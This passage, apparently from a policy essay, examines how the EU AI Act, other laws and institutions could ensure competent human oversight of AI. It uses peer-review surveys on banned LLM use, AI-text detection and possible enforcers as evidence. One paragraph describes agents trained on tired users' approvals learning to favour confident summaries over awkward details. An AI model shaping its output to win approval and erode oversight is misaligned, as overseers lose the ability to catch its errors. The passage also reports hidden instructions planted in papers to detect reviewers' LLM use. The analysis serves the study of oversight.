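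Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, organisations that use high-risk systems must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". They must also keep the systems' automatic logs for at least six months.

Neither article requires a competence test, a minimum amount of practice or a renewal date. A hospital could appoint an excellent radiologist in 2028 and still rely on the same qualification in 2038, even if the radiologist had spent the years between mostly approving the software's readings. A regulator could argue that the radiologist was no longer competent, but the hospital would have no duty to check. American reactor operators, by contrast, take an operating test every year.

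Some organisations offer even less evidence. IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, warns that teams asked to document human oversight point to an organisational chart and assume that is enough. The chart shows who is responsible for oversight, but not whether they are able to do it.

A 2026 amendment relaxed a related duty. Organisations previously had to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff knew enough about AI. They must now support the development of that knowledge, but they don't have to "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual", according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The same amendment postponed the high-risk rules until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring, and until 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices, according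 to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). There is therefore no record yet of how regulators will judge an overseer's competence.

### What reviewers can do

Vague requirements for human review are common. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, bills, guidance and other documents on governments' use of algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by machines, 14 emphasise a person's discretion to disagree with the machine, and seven call for "meaningful" human input.

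A restriction on solely automated decisions is easy to satisfy, because an agency can add someone who approves everything. Letting reviewers override the algorithm doesn't necessarily help either. Green cites evidence that American judges often overrode algorithms that recommended releasing defendants before trial, which led to more detention. Police in London trusted a live facial recognition system too much, judging its matches correct at three times the true rate. None of the policies that call for meaningful oversight defines it. SB 947 goes further than a restriction on sole reliance, because it requires reviewers to look for corroboration, but it sets no standard for how well they must do this.

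Green's evidence mostly concerns predictions and risk scores, and some of it is positive. Child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, for example, overrode many of their algorithm's errors. But failures of oversight are common enough to support his main recommendation, that agencies should have to prove in advance that their proposed form of oversight works. Agencies would publish a written justification and need approval after public review before using the algorithm. That would give regulators evidence to examine, though a test before adoption can't show whether people lose skill afterwards.

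Evidence that a human can oversee an AI system also has to match the job that person will do. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, distinguish three jobs: taking over when the system fails, detecting its errors, and working with it so well that the team outperforms either the human or the system alone. A radiologist might be good at spotting false alarms but too slow to read the day's scans during an outage. A regulator who tested only error detection would miss that weakness.

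*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that "oversight degrades the overseer" when people supervise AI agents, which carry out many steps with little human input. Agents repeatedly ask for approval and produce more plans, actions and explanations than anyone can read. Users stop paying close attention and start relying on shortcuts, such as assuming that code is right if it passes its tests. Over time, they may also lose the skills needed to notice mistakes.

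Mitchell and colleagues describe a further danger when developers train the next version of an agent on users' approvals. If tired users approve confident summaries more readily than awkward details, training can lead the agent to produce more of these summaries, making the next user's job even harder.

Mitchell and colleagues' remedies include having people record their own view before they see the agent's, planting known errors, enforcing breaks, rotating staff and having everyone regularly do the underlying work without AI. They would also stop assigning oversight to people who benefit when the agent's work is approved. Several of these measures produce records that an inspector could check. For example, an overseer whose reviews keep getting shorter while the agent's tasks get more complex may have stopped reading. But they acknowledge that monitoring staff this closely is a form of surveillance.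 People who know that managers time their reviews can also leave a window open without reading it.

This argument draws on earlier research and users' own reports, and Mitchell and colleagues have not tested the remedies together. The claim about fatigue is better supported than the claim about lasting loss of skill, for which the colonoscopy studies gave only weak evidence. Both claims are reasons to check overseers regularly instead of relying on their original qualifications.

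### Banned use in peer review and at work

Regulators would have to do much more to enforce the complementarity-only rule than to enforce these laws, because the rule would forbid many uses of AI even when staff checked the result carefully. Some of the best evidence on whether people would comply comes from academic peer review, in which researchers assess each other's papers before publication.

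Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, studied ICML, a large machine-learning conference with nearly 18,000 reviewers. The organisers banned some reviewers from using large language models (LLMs) at all. They allowed others to use them to understand a paper or polish their own writing, but not to judge the paper or draft the review. Afterwards, 1,486 reviewers and other conference officials answered an anonymous survey:

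| Policy | Reviewers who reported using an LLM | Reviewers who reported forbidden use |
|---|---:|---:|
| Complete ban | 22.5% | 22.5% |
| Limited use allowed | 91.5% | 36.5% |

The limited policy is closer to the complementarity-only rule, under which people would still have a general-purpose model on their computers but could use it only for some tasks. More than a third of the reviewers under this policy admitted using AI in ways it didn't allow. Many blamed their workload or said they were unsure what was allowed. Hospital staff would probably find it at least as hard to remember which of their tasks counted as beyond human ability.

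Far fewer people reported using an LLM under the complete ban, and a ban can be useful even if many people break it, as speed limits are. But the ban may not explain the whole difference, because the conference took reviewers' preferences into account and assigned only some reviewers at random. People who ignored the rules may also have been less willing to answer the survey.

Kim and colleagues cite a study of 48,340 people in which about half of employees reported using AI in ways that violated their organisation's policy. More than half said they had hidden their use of AI and presented its output as their own. Some of the violations may have involved confidential data or unapproved software rather than forbidden tasks, so the figure doesn't show how many people would ignore a ban on particular kinds of work. But in Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, many of the programmers used AI even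 after a simple instruction to work without it.

Hidden use can be more dangerous than open use. Suppose two radiologists read each scan, each misses 10 per cent of tumours, and their mistakes are independent. Together they miss 1 per cent. If both secretly copy the answers of a model that misses 5 per cent, the hospital still believes it has two independent opinions. Each radiologist becomes more accurate, but together they miss 5 per cent of tumours instead of 1 per cent.

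### How well detection works

The ICML organisers caught some reviewers by hiding instructions in papers to reveal when someone had fed one to an LLM. Kim and colleagues report that this identified several hundred reviews that broke the rules. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) report in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* that the conference rejected 497 papers, about 2 per cent of all submissions, because 398 of their submitters had broken the rules as reviewers.

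This method works when the enforcer controls the document and the user gives the whole file to a model. A reviewer who typed a question in their own words would avoid detection. A hospital inspector couldn't safely hide instructions in patients' records, because the instructions could distort the answers of AI tools that staff were allowed to use.

AI-text detectors are less precise. Under the complete ban, the detector that Kim and colleagues used classed only 52.2 per cent of reviews as human-written, while 77.5 per cent of surveyed reviewers said they had used no LLM. Some reviewers may have lied or declined to answer, and the detector may have been wrong about others. Kim and colleagues also cite a test on 50,156 reviews in which five detectors often labelled human reviews as AI-written because an LLM had polished the wording.

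When few people cheat, a large share of accusations can be false even if the detector is accurate. Suppose a detector identifies 80 per cent of AI-written reports and wrongly flags 1 per cent of human ones. If AI wrote 2,000 of 10,000 reports, the detector correctly flags 1,600 and wrongly flags 80, so about 5 per cent of accusations are false. If AI wrote only 100, it correctly flags 80 and wrongly flags 99, so more than half are false. A ban that most people obeyed would therefore be hard to enforce fairly with this detector. Researchers could still use it to estimate how common AI use was across a profession, as long as nobody used it to punish individuals.

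Much of the work covered by the complementarity-only rule would leave no distinctive text. A diagnosis may be one word, and a manager's decision may be a signature. AI use may not be detectable from results either. At ICML, the choice of policy had almost no effect on reviewers' scores or on which papers the conference accepted.

Requiring disclosure is a milder alternative. ICLR, another machine-learning conference, lets authors and reviewers use LLMs if they say so and take responsibility for the output. It rejects papers that use LLMs extensively without disclosing it. People can still hide their AI use, but they have less reason to when they can use it openly. A complete ban rules out open use, so an organisation may learn less about how its staff work.

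### Who could enforce a limit

Regulators could try to enforce a limit through several organisations, each of which sees only part of the work:

| Enforcer | What it can observe | How people could avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Requests to its own models | Disguise the request or use another model |
| Employer | Software and accounts on its own equipment | Use a personal phone |
| Licensing body | Qualifications, complaints and test results | Use AI between tests |
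| Auditor of unaided skill | Performance in a room without AI | Practise only what the test covers |

Model providers are well placed to block some harmful output. The amended AI Act bans systems made to generate intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and other systems that could foreseeably produce such images and lack adequate safeguards. A provider can often recognise such an image from its content. But a summary of a patient's record looks the same whether the hospital needed it in two minutes or could have waited for a doctor to write it. To apply the complementarity-only rule, the provider would need to know the deadline, which staff were available and what they could do.

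Anyone with a copy of a downloadable model and a suitable computer can run it without the provider's involvement. The AI Act deals with this by regulating certain uses. It exempts many free and open-source systems, but the exemption ends when someone puts one into service for a high-risk purpose. A hospital that downloads a model to help decide on treatment could therefore still have legal duties, even if nobody can control who has a copy.

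Employers have more information because they choose the software, assign the work and can keep logs. A regulator can also fine them. But an employer that saves money when staff use AI has little reason to look for violations, and it would need intrusive monitoring to find out whether someone had read an AI's answer on a personal phone. Small firms and freelancers would be especially hard to inspect.

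Licensing bodies can put pressure on individuals, because a doctor or pilot who loses a licence can't easily move to another employer. They could require a test without AI at each renewal. But they can't see what people do between tests, and they have no authority over the many programmers and office workers who don't need a licence.

Testing people's unaided skill largely avoids the need to detect undeclared AI use. Suppose a hospital's 40 radiologists read 200,000 scans a year. To enforce a ban on AI use, someone would have to establish how they had read each scan, or at least a large sample. Testing every radiologist for half a day would take 20 working days in total. The examiners would need to keep phones out of the room, but they wouldn't need to know which models the radiologists had used during the year or where those models came from. The hospital would still need to give its staff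 enough practice to pass.

Foreign competition limits all of these enforcers. The AI Act covers foreign suppliers and users when someone uses the system's output in the European Union, but a European inspector can't easily visit an office overseas and would often have to act against the buyer instead. This is practical for hospitals that send scans abroad, because health authorities already inspect hospitals. It is much less practical for translation or software, where there are many small buyers and few can tell how a supplier did the work. Some of that work would move abroad, as with Gates's reserved factory jobs.

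### Where enforcement is realistic

Regulators could enforce the performance reading for fixed equipment that they approve before use. A nuclear regulator can check a reactor protection system against a written time limit, and an aviation regulator can specify when an airline may use the autopilot. Regulators could also enforce the strict reading for such equipment, although it would reduce safety. The comparative reading would require regulators to retest people and machines every time either changed.

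For general-purpose AI, a ban is realistic only where someone already controls which devices people bring in, such as an examination hall or a secure control room. In an ordinary office, none of the three readings can be enforced at a reasonable cost. The boundary of human ability is too unclear for staff to follow reliably, and a regulator could see too little of their work. India's handloom inspectors have trouble with enforcement even though power looms are large, noisy and stay in one place.

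Regulators could instead require a minimum amount of practice, and tests taken without AI, in workplaces where failures can kill people and the state already licenses staff or inspects the site. Nuclear and aviation regulators have the inspectors and simulators to do this now. Medical regulators could start with radiologists and endoscopists, whose ability to detect abnormalities without AI is easier to measure than most clinical judgement. For decisions such as dismissals, labour regulators could require reviewers to record their own reasons before seeing the software's recommendation, and could check a random sample of these records. Reviewers could still consult a chatbot in private, so the checks would need to include interviews in which they explain their reasons without help.
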